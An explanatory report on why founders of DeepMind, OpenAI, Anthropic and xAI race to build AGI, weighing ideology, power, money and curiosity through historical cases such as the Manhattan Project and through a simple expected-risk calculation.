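# Why Tech Founders Are Racing to Build AGI: Ideology, Megalomania or Money

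## The founders, the race and the three explanations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A few companies are racing to build it. The best known of their founders and funders are Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and the investor Peter Thiel. Musk also runs the rocket maker SpaceX, and Thiel has invested in space companies as well as AI.

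The leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction, as the physicist Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), yet they have kept building it. Observers usually attribute this to ideology, to a hunger for power and glory that critics call megalomania, or to money.

### What the companies are trying to build

Definitions of AGI vary from company to company. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects several other definitions. A 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security defined AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed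 five levels, from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person). Under a financial test, AGI has arrived once it generates $100 billion in profits.

The wording has had commercial consequences. For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a clause that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived. The two companies dropped the clause in April 2026, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

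Aguirre prefers to define AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. A chess program has a lot of one kind of intelligence but no generality, so it doesn't qualify. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work.

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it does well on a task. Models have improved as developers have used more compute, data and weights, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers speak of "scaling laws". So a company can, to a large extent, buy progress. Compute is the largest cost of the race, so even a founder with no interest in being rich needs money to pay for it.

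### The companies, 2010 to 2026

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis remembered it as a tiny company in "a very unfashionable area". Google bought it in 2014, then its largest European acquisition, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*.

OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) announced that its donors, including Thiel, had committed $1 billion, and that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. But by July 2019 the organisation was saying that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power", in a passage that Willison reproduces, and Microsoft was investing. Musk had left by then, after a quarrel that he later took to court.

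Amodei trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. He left OpenAI with a group of colleagues and founded Anthropic with them in 2021. Musk started xAI in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta, which already had a large AI research arm, set up a unit devoted to superintelligence in 2025. In February 2026 Musk merged xAI into SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives the combined company's value as $1.25 trillion.

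Aguirre points out that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the specific goal of building AGI. Meta and Microsoft were already giants when they adopted that goal, and ordinary commercial motives are nearly enough to explain why they did. The four start-ups are harder to explain, and the founders' motives matter most in their case.

By December 2026 the race is close and very expensive. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The offering raised a record $81 billion. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). He called six weeks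 substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than a year ahead of Chinese models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the source for these details, also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

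Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman published a blog post calling for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. In the same post, he called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

### Motives and stated reasons

In this report, a motive is a goal without which the person would have acted differently. A stated reason is what the person says about why they acted. It may be the motive, part of it, or something that merely sounds good.

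Musk's merger of SpaceX with xAI in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to infer a motive from the reasons given for a decision. In the announcement, quoted in Forrester's *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI* (2026), Musk gave an economic reason, that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to generate AI compute, and a cosmic one, to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) added a reason Musk had not stressed, that xAI owed billions, earned little, and needed rescuing. These reasons could all be true. To find the motive, we would have to know whether Musk would still have merged the companies if xAI had been solvent, or if computing in orbit had looked hopeless, and nobody can test that. The next best approach is to look for choices in which he had to give up one goal for another, because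 they show what economists call a revealed preference.

Ideology here is a neutral term for a shared set of beliefs about what the future holds and what people should do about it. Someone who thinks that AI will soon cure most major diseases, and that careful people should be the ones to build it, has an ideology in this sense, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

"Megalomania" needs more work, because as a charge it is too vague to test. It runs together at least three things:

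- **A desire for control.** This leaves traces in voting rights, board seats and the terms a founder will or won't accept from partners.
- **A desire for recognition.** Here the evidence is about credit: who was first, whose name is on it, who gets the prize.
- **An inflated view of oneself.** The test is the gap between what a person claims to be able to do and what he has done.

People can have one of these without the others. Hassabis sold his company to Google within four years of founding it, which would be odd for a man bent on control. Yet *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) describes him as scrambling to recapture his "magic and glory". That description deserves only modest weight, because VandeHei is condensing a book by the journalist Kevin Roose. Hassabis also shows why the third item is hard to judge, since a very high opinion of oneself is inflated only if it is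 wrong. When he said in 2010 that his start-up would recreate intelligence and use it to answer the world's biggest questions, he might well have sounded grandiose, but he now has a share of a Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

None of this amounts to a clinical diagnosis. Megalomania is not a disorder in current psychiatric manuals. Narcissism, the nearest scientific term, is a trait that everyone has to some degree. Narcissistic personality disorder involves a lasting pattern that impairs a person's life or causes distress, and diagnosing it requires an examination. Since 1973, the American Psychiatric Association has told its members not to offer professional opinions on public figures they have not examined. Outsiders working from interviews and court exhibits are in a worse position than psychiatrists to make a diagnosis, but they can record who demanded control of what, and when.

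### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Aguirre finds all three explanations at work in the race. Companies see a chance to capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating labour. Those pursuing superintelligence cite grand visions such as curing all diseases and reversing aging. "Less charitably", he adds, the driver is power. That is probably right as a description of the whole field, but a list that includes everything cannot be wrong about any particular founder. It is more useful to set the explanations against one another:

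- **Ideology:** the founder builds AGI because he believes it will shape the future and that someone ought to build it well. Without the belief he would be doing something else.
- **Power and recognition:** he builds it because he wants to be the one in charge, or the one whom history credits. If someone else did it equally well, he would be disappointed.
- **Money:** he builds it because it pays. If another industry promised more, he would go there.

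The three explanations predict different behaviour only when a founder has to give something up. Otherwise, a founder who wants to save the world, run it or own a large part of it will raise capital, hire the best researchers and release products.

| The founder must choose between | Ideology predicts | Power and recognition predict | Money predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and control | He takes whichever serves the mission, and gives up wealth easily | He keeps control and accepts less money | He sells control if the price is right |
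| Control and the mission | He hands over to people more likely to succeed | He keeps control even if the project suffers | He does whatever raises the value of his stake |
| Keeping pace, and slowing down while a rival takes the lead | He slows if he fears haste more than the rival, and races if he fears the rival more | He races, unless everyone slows together or restraint brings him honour | He slows only if customers, investors or governments make it worth his while |

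The ideology column is the weakest because ideology can explain too many different choices. A founder who sincerely believes that only he can be trusted with AGI will hold on to control just as a power-seeker would, and Aguirre thinks every participant in the race believes something like this. The choice between control and the mission is therefore the most informative of the three, as long as the founder has reason to think the person who would take control instead is competent and careful.

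OpenAI once committed to that choice in writing. In its Charter, it promises to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, so a founder could easily avoid the clause.

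Critics have applied the same kind of test to Amodei. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) observed in September that Amodei was very concerned about the speed of AI and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". This is less decisive than it sounds, because someone who wanted to slow AI down might still want the IPO. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company can pull its competitors toward better practice, and has more influence over them when it leads. Someone who believes that would want the $81 billion too. Amodei also maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a good part of its lead for the sake of its mission, which is the right sort of evidence if the cases hold up.

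The November delay does not show whether Amodei is driven by ideology or money, because it left him richer. It did set Anthropic back, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 further employees off the teams that build its models. But Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's trading cannot establish that investors were rewarding caution, and Amodei could not have counted on the rise. He has said the delay will continue if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. An extension that investors disliked would be much stronger evidence of ideology.

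Support for a general slowdown is even weaker evidence. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) records that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal to pace the industry. A founder who cared only about winning could support one too, because the leader keeps his lead when everyone slows down.

### Four questions inside "why the race?"

People who argue about the founders' motives are often answering different questions.

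Few investors wanted to hear about AGI when DeepMind was founded in 2010, so quick money is a poor explanation for starting it. Hassabis says his motive was curiosity about intelligence, and Amodei cites disease, including illnesses in his own family. A long-term bet on wealth or fame would fit the founding dates just as well as these motives.

**Why start another lab?** Belief in the benefits of AGI cannot by itself explain why OpenAI was founded, because DeepMind was already pursuing those benefits with Google's money. The founder of a second or fourth company needs a further reason. OpenAI wrote in 2015 that it would be important to have a leading institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own self-interest, which implies some doubt about the existing institutions. Amodei similarly says the industry is safer with Anthropic in it than without. Such doubts may be well founded,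 but someone who simply wanted his own laboratory would say the same things, so belief and self-regard are hardest to separate here.

AI companies are spending so much, so fast mainly because of scaling. *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, in its share offering, Anthropic warned investors of huge computing costs and fierce competition with OpenAI. People who invest on this scale expect a return, which puts pressure on founders whatever they personally want. OpenAI once tried to contain that pressure by capping what shareholders could earn.

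Amodei argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe development is possible. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that competitive pressure may make developers less cautious, which raises the risk of losing control of an AI system. With rivals a few months behind, founders with quite different goals might all decide to continue. VandeHei describes Hassabis as a scientist forced to sprint in a race he never wanted, along a technical path he doubted. If that is accurate, Hassabis's goals don't help much in predicting how fast Google DeepMind will move.

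## How sociologists and historians study motives in technology races

Outsiders know that Hassabis never wanted a race largely because he has said so. Anyone who studies motives faces this problem, because the person who knows most about why he acted also has the most to gain from a flattering answer. In 1940 the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, then a graduate student, suggested a way to use such testimony without believing it or discarding it.

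### Reasons that a setting accepts

In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive*, Mills observed that people mostly state their motives when someone asks them to account for an act, and that they choose words likely to satisfy whoever is asking. Each setting has its own stock of acceptable reasons, which he called a vocabulary of motive. In one of his examples, a labour leader says he wants better living standards for workers, but a businessman says the labour leader really wants money for himself. In another, a radical says a professor stays out of politics because he fears for his job, while the professor says he just likes finding out how things work. In both cases, each man believes his own explanation and thinks the other's hides the real motive.

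A stated reason is therefore primarily evidence about the setting in which it was given. In 2015 OpenAI was trying to hire researchers whom Google could pay far more, and it said it would put humanity's interests above its own, a reason those researchers would respect. Anthropic's share offering likewise warned about costs and competition, which investors ask about. Both companies may have been entirely sincere. Mills's argument also applies to the founders' critics. Someone who says the race is "really" about money or ego is using the vocabulary of a circle that regards these as deeper motives than ideals.

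Mills thought that the motives people state can affect what they do. People often ask themselves beforehand how they would justify an act, and drop the plan if they have no acceptable answer. Someone who plays a part for long enough may also acquire its motives. A founder who talks about safety to attract safety-minded researchers has to face them whenever he wants to cut corners, and after ten years he may believe what he says.

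Many later sociologists studied only the talk. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society objects that this tradition in effect treats conduct as if it had no motives at all. That's a fair complaint, and anyone who wants to know why a founder acted has to go beyond his words. Historians have a few ways of doing so:

- Compare what he told the public with what he told friends and colleagues.
- Look for choices that cost him something he wanted.
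- Find out whether he had the reason before he made the decision.
- See what he did once the reason no longer applied.

### Private letters and public modesty

Robert K. Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, relied heavily on letters and diaries in a 1957 paper on fights over priority, the credit for discovering something first. Scientists, including some of the greatest, had fought over it for three centuries. When the Royal Society set up a committee to judge whether Newton or Leibniz had invented calculus, Newton, the society's president, packed the committee, steered its work and anonymously wrote a preface to its report.

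Merton thought vanity explained too little about scientists' fights over credit, because modest men got into them too, as did bystanders who had nothing to gain. His explanation was that science rewards originality with recognition, so a scientist who is denied credit loses his reward, and his colleagues see someone breaking a rule. If Merton is right, a founder's hunger for credit may reflect the profession that trained him as much as his personality. This matters more for Hassabis and Amodei, who both came out of research science, than for Musk or Thiel.

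Scientists also learn to be humble, so they tend to hide their wish for credit. According to Merton's follow-up, *Resistance to the Study of Multiple Discoveries*, when a biographer writes that a scientist cared little about priority, there is a good chance that the same book describes the scientist fighting over it a few pages later. The surgeon Harvey Cushing wrote that his fellow surgeon William Halsted was indifferent to priority. A biography of Cushing quotes the remark, and about twenty pages later it prints a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by "about six years (or five)". Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber counted more than 150 occasions on which Freud took an interest in priority, including in his dreams, although Freud's biographer wrote that the subject bored him.

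Merton also cites a survey in which eminent American scientists said what motivated them. Personal curiosity came first and rivalry second. Scientists are supposed to say curiosity, and rivalry is slightly embarrassing to admit, so the survey probably understates rivalry. For the same reason, when people admit to motives that their own circle would disapprove of, those motives deserve extra weight.

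Private statements have audiences too. In September 1962 President Kennedy told a crowd at Rice University that Americans had chosen to go to the Moon because it was hard. Two months later, in a meeting he recorded, he told the head of NASA, James Webb, that he was "not that interested in space" and that the point was to get there before the Soviet Union. Most historians take the recording as the better guide to his motives, and they are probably right. But Kennedy was rejecting Webb's case for a broader space programme, so he had a reason to sound single-minded.

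### Telescopes as monuments

Alexander MacDonald, an economist at NASA, looked at what people were willing to pay for. His 2017 history, *The Long Space Age*, covers American space exploration from before the government took it over. In the nineteenth century, space exploration mostly meant observatories, and private donors paid for most of the large ones.

James Lick, who had made a fortune in San Francisco property, considered spending it on a pyramid in the city bigger than the Great Pyramid. Scientific advisers talked him into a telescope more powerful than any in existence. He gave up the pyramid without much trouble, but he kept the record-breaking size and is buried beneath the telescope, which suggests that he wanted a monument more than astronomy.

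Charles Yerkes, a Chicago streetcar magnate who had once gone to prison for larceny, paid for an even larger telescope in the 1890s. MacDonald reads gifts like this one as signals. In economics, a signal is a costly, visible act from which other people infer something they can't observe directly. Bankers and Chicago society had reason to doubt Yerkes's standing, and being able to give away the world's largest telescope made him look sound.

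This exposes a weakness in judging people by their sacrifices. A signal works only if the sender gives something up, so someone who wanted a reputation would make a large public sacrifice. Lick's gift is also weak evidence because he was old and ill and couldn't keep the money anyway. The most informative sacrifices are those that nobody was likely to hear about, and founders whose decisions routinely make the news have few chances to make them.

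Vanity did not harm the astronomy at the Lick Observatory, where an astronomer discovered a fifth moon of Jupiter in 1892, a little over four years after it opened. Showing that a founder wants a monument wouldn't show that what he is building is worthless or dangerous.

### Los Alamos after the German threat had passed

The best-known case of a motive that stopped applying comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory that year with the British team, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He seems to have been the only scientist there who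 quit on these grounds. Most of the others were still there when Germany surrendered in May 1945 and when the first bomb exploded in July.

Rotblat wrote about this in 1985, in a memoir that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History excerpts as *Rotblat Account*. From conversations before and after he left, he gathered several reasons why people had stayed:

- Scientific curiosity was the most common. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test.
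- Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly.
- Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers.

Rotblat thought that scientists with a social conscience were a minority and that the rest were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

Nearly all the scientists stayed after the German threat had gone, but that doesn't show that the threat had been a pretext. Some of them didn't know that it had gone. Stan Norris, a biographer of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, points out that Groves tried to restrict the news to keep the scientists working. Others knew by May 1945 and never stopped to think about it. Richard Feynman later said that he had joined because of Germany, and that it didn't occur to him to reconsider when Germany fell. Robert Wilson, who led the group in which Rotblat worked,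 said decades later that he couldn't understand why he hadn't walked out. The threat may well have been their motive for joining, but by 1945 they had colleagues, momentum and a nearly finished problem, and they no longer needed the original reason to stay. A founder who entered AI to keep it out of the wrong hands could likewise continue after the danger had changed.

Rotblat's motives are less clear than the famous story suggests, because he gave a different reason at the time. Security officers had a dossier accusing him of spying. The accusations did not hold up when he challenged them, but the officers still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He agreed with James Chadwick, the head of the British team, to say that he was worried about his wife. He had in fact left her behind in Poland, and she did not survive the war.

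Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Rotblat left the Manhattan Project partly because Chadwick pushed him out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to go home and see their old boss, a known Communist. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. In his 1985 account, Rotblat warned readers that he had left out personal elements, and that they were not unimportant. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers also differ from his account at some points.

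Rotblat's explanations fit Mills's argument that people give the motives their audience will accept. In 1944, the security officers could accept that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, but not that he objected on grounds of conscience. In 1985, he was writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose readers wanted to hear about conscience, and he left out his personal reasons.

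According to Rotblat, Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked but stayed for another eight months. He later told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that the news about Germany, not the dinner, had made him decide to leave. The timing fits his account, although the row over the French scientists also broke out in December.

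A later choice is better evidence of what Rotblat cared about. In 1949 he applied to leave nuclear physics for a medical college in London. Chadwick, who wanted to keep him, told him he was close to election to the Royal Society and would never be elected if he left. He left anyway, and the society didn't elect him until he was 86. This account, in Brown's *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), comes from an interview with Rotblat, so it is still his own story. But he gave up something scientists badly want, and the explanation doesn't depend on what General Groves was doing about the French. Brown concludes that the departure from Los Alamos was far more complicated than Rotblat's version "but no less noble".

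### Curiosity as a fourth motive

The usual choice between ideology, power and money leaves out curiosity, the reason Rotblat heard most often. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, described it most famously in 1954. He said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded.

People quote the remark as a confession, usually without mentioning the setting. Oppenheimer was testifying at a hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance, and he was explaining why he had dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb once others found a design that would work. His accusers held the earlier opposition against him. He may have meant every word, but a technical reason for changing his mind was also much safer to give there than a moral one.

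Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, has used the same language as Oppenheimer. In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked him why he continued research he thought governments might misuse. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The admission was awkward, which makes it more believable. In 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and told *The New York Times* that he no longer quoted Oppenheimer's line. He was 75, so he had less to lose by leaving than a younger researcher would have had.

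Hinton said he consoled himself with the normal excuse that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. Merton had examined that argument sixty years earlier. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, which suggests that most discoveries would be made without any particular discoverer. But historians usually know only who succeeded, and rarely how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many people must be working on a problem to make a discovery inevitable. The excuse is weaker for Hinton than for most because he kept working on neural networks through years when most of the field had given up on them.

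By 2023 the Oppenheimer story had become a way for people in AI to explain themselves. Altman told *The New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible", in what he called a paraphrase of Oppenheimer, and mentioned that the two men share a birthday.

People motivated by curiosity should behave differently from people with the other three motives. They should keep working after the original purpose has gone, as most researchers at Los Alamos did. They shouldn't mind much who runs the laboratory as long as they have the equipment, which in AI means compute, and they should lose interest once the problem is solved. This describes many employees of AI companies, but it fits the founders less well because they spend their time raising money and hiring other people to do the research, which is a poor way to satisfy curiosity.

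### The visioneers and the order of reasons

The historian W. Patrick McCray coined the word "visioneer" for people who combine a grand picture of the future with real engineering. His main examples are Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who designed space colonies in the 1970s, and Eric Drexler, who promoted nanotechnology, the manufacture of things molecule by molecule. According to Times Higher Education's *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, visioneers went beyond speculation and produced detailed design studies. Library Journal's *The Visioneers* adds that a key part of their role was promoting the dream outside the research community and describing what a field might become with proper funding.

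McCray argues that both movements were a reaction to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome which warned that population and economic growth would run up against the Earth's limits. Reason's *Premature Prophets* finds this convincing. O'Neill's published reasons fit McCray's argument. His 1974 article in *Physics Today* offered space colonies as a way to protect the biosphere from industrial pollution and the planet from overheating, as Leachman recounts for McCray's university.

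But O'Neill had started earlier. He applied to become an astronaut when NASA began to take civilian scientists in the 1960s, and it turned him down. In 1969 he asked his best first-year students at Princeton whether a planet's surface is really the right place for an expanding technological civilisation, and he liked the answers so much that he kept calculating. The report came out three years later, so it can't have been his original reason, though it probably explains why he found an audience in 1974, after several journals had rejected his article. His wish to go to space came before the environmental argument, but that doesn't make the argument insincere, because people who already want something are quick to notice good reasons for it.

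Drexler, by contrast, began as a follower of O'Neill and then moved to nanotechnology, which promised to overcome the same limits without leaving Earth. He changed the technology but kept the goal, as we would expect if ideology motivated him. We can also ask what stayed the same when founders who have backed several technologies switched between them.

### Promises that work whether or not anyone believes them

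The sociology of expectations studies salesmanship like the visioneers'. Its basic finding is that promises about a technology help bring it about. In the early 1990s, the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described the steps. Someone promises that a technology will do great things. If enough people accept the promise, funders set money aside for it, and researchers who want the money have to work towards it. Competitors join because staying out is too risky. The promise becomes a requirement whether or not the person who made it was sincere.

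The economic sociologist Jens Beckert explains why investors go along with this. Nobody can calculate the return on something that doesn't exist yet, so investors rely on a plausible story about the future and act as if it were true. He calls such stories "fictional expectations" because nobody can know at the time whether they are right, though some turn out to be.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies both ideas to AGI. Ordinary hype raises expectations for a product and soon ends in disappointment when the product falls short. "Deep hype" is built on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so disappointment keeps being postponed. He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that help sustain it. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it's for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects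 on government, the economy, geopolitics, ethics and human survival.

A vague promise can attract backers who want quite different things, and unlike a narrow one, such as a new kind of insulin, it can survive the failure of any one application. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest private funding round ever for a technology start-up, while researchers still couldn't agree on what AGI meant. Warnings can attract backers too. A founder who says that AGI might end humanity makes it sound powerful, and makes himself sound like the responsible person to be in charge of it.

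Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as technically infeasible, which was defensible in 2025 but is much harder to defend at the end of 2026. The mechanism he describes doesn't depend on that, since promises also drew money into railways and electricity, and both worked. A more serious problem is his claim that the ambiguity is deliberate. His evidence is public statements that benefited the people who made them, but a founder who believed every word would have said the same things and benefited just as much.

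Some of the promises could be checked. He cites a 2011 estimate by DeepMind's Shane Legg of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a date Legg was still giving in 2023. Someone who only wanted to keep investors waiting would have had little reason to name a year, and less reason to stick to it.

A founder's success in raising money therefore shows that investors found his story plausible, or feared being left out if it came true. It is not evidence about his own beliefs in either direction.

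### Scientists who want several things at once

Investors who can't evaluate a technology have to evaluate the person behind it. Steven Shapin, a historian of science at Harvard, emphasized this in *The Scientific Life* (2008), a study of scientists who work in industry or start companies. Venture capitalists told him that they looked for character, commitment and passion because nobody could forecast the market for something new. Other investors share this preference, including John Doerr, who likes to say that he backs missionaries rather than mercenaries. A Silicon Valley founder who talks about his mission is therefore also telling financiers what they want to hear, and one who said he was motivated by money might raise less funding.

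The entrepreneurial scientists Shapin studied wanted to do interesting science, cure diseases, get rich, enjoy themselves and escape university committees, and they saw nothing odd about having all these motives. Shapin thinks scientists in industry often had more freedom than the myth of the pure university researcher suggests. In his view, outsiders get this history wrong because they tend to assume that science is pure and business is greedy, and that anyone who does both must be hiding something.

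Sorting founders by motive is difficult when either of two goals would have been enough. A founder might have started his company to cure diseases even with no prospect of wealth, and might equally have started it for the wealth alone. If a motive is a goal without which he would not have acted, then neither goal was his motive, though he plainly had reasons. It makes more sense to ask which goal he would give up first if he couldn't have both. He may not have considered this until a partner or rival forced him to choose.

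### Few cases and selective records

Historians of the Manhattan Project have a single case in Rotblat, and McCray bases his argument mainly on two men. Such cases can show that a motive is possible and how it works, but not how common it is among technology founders. Surveys and computer analysis of technology leaders' writing cover many more people, but they rely mostly on what those people choose to say.

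The choice of cases is also biased towards founders who succeeded. In the late 1990s Ben Goertzel, who later helped to popularise the term AGI, ran a New York start-up called Webmind that was trying to build a thinking machine. It collapsed in 2001, and hardly anyone now asks whether he did it for money or glory, as writers do about founders who ended up with both. Those writers can easily conclude that a man who became rich and powerful was after wealth and power, when he may have had no more reason to expect them than Goertzel did.

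The surviving papers are rarely a fair sample. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, the box holding his notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he never recovered it. He wrote his account forty years later, knowing about Hiroshima and the hydrogen bomb. Today's founders leave far more records, but many of their private messages became public only because Musk sued OpenAI, and lawyers on each side chose which ones to quote.

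## What the founders believe about AI and how belief leads to building

Altman emailed Musk in May 2015, seven months before they announced OpenAI, and the email later came out in Musk's lawsuit. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation" if it worked. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

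### From a prediction to a company

Altman's email states or takes for granted four beliefs:

1. AGI is possible, and near enough to plan for.
2. It will do enormous good or enormous harm.
3. Nobody can stop it.
4. It will go better if we are the ones who build it.

The second belief would normally be a reason to stay away, since people who think a technology might kill everyone don't usually go into business making it. The third removes that reason, because if it is true, refusing to build AGI only changes who builds it. Someone who accepts the first three beliefs could still become a lobbyist or a security researcher, and only the fourth gives them a reason to start a company.

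Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since around 2000, holds the first two beliefs as firmly as any founder but rejects the other two. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with Nate Soares, he argues that governments could stop the race by treaty and that no developer, however careful, knows how to build superintelligence and survive.

In the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave, Anthropic calls its own existence "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast.

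The belief that nobody can stop AGI is partly self-fulfilling. Founders who start companies because they think AGI is inevitable hire researchers and buy compute, which makes AGI harder to stop and gives the next founder a better reason to agree with them. The belief could still be true, and it was probably truer in 2026 than in 2015.

People can also share the first three beliefs and draw opposite conclusions. Kevin Roose found an example while interviewing more than 150 people for *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), a history of the race. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of Roose's reporting by 龙, says that OpenAI needed money in 2017 and that its co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed auctioning rights to its future AGI to governments. They reasoned that governments would eventually seize something so important to national security, so OpenAI might as well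 sell it now and use the proceeds. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was appalled, and wrote to them in December 2017 that the plan would intensify an arms race and damage the organisation's moral legitimacy. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) names China and Russia as two of the countries involved. OpenAI says it briefly considered becoming an international project and never considered selling AGI to any country.

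### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose a founder thinks the chance that AI kills everyone is 10% if he stays out and 9% if he takes part. With about eight billion people alive, that one-point reduction would save 80 million lives in expectation. Hardly any other career could save as many, so he has a very strong reason to build AGI even if he doesn't care about money or fame.

Suppose a founder has a one-in-four chance of being the first to build AGI, and that his rivals would run a 10% risk of destroying the world if one of them were first. To bring the total risk down to 9%, his own risk must be only 6%, since a quarter of 6% plus three-quarters of 10% is 9%. He therefore has to believe that he is 40% less likely than his rivals to destroy the world, and that his joining the race won't make everyone hurry.

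| The founder's choice | Risk if he builds it first | Risk added by a faster race | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | – | 10% |
| Joins, more careful than rivals | 6% | none | 9% |
| Joins, more careful than rivals | 6% | 1 point | 10% |
| Joins, no more careful | 10% | none | 10% |
| Joins, no more careful | 10% | 1 point | 11% |

In general, joining lowers the risk only if

chance of being first × (rivals' risk − own risk) > risk added by joining.

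A new AI company can reduce the overall risk if it shames or pressures the others into better practice, as Amodei hopes Anthropic will. Without that effect, a founder who is no more careful than other builders has no safety reason to build, and he has a safety reason not to build if doing so would speed up the race.

Higher stakes make the right answer more important but don't change what it is. Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 or 20%, and Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. If those figures are about right, a careful founder does even more good than in the example, and one who overrates his own care does even more harm.

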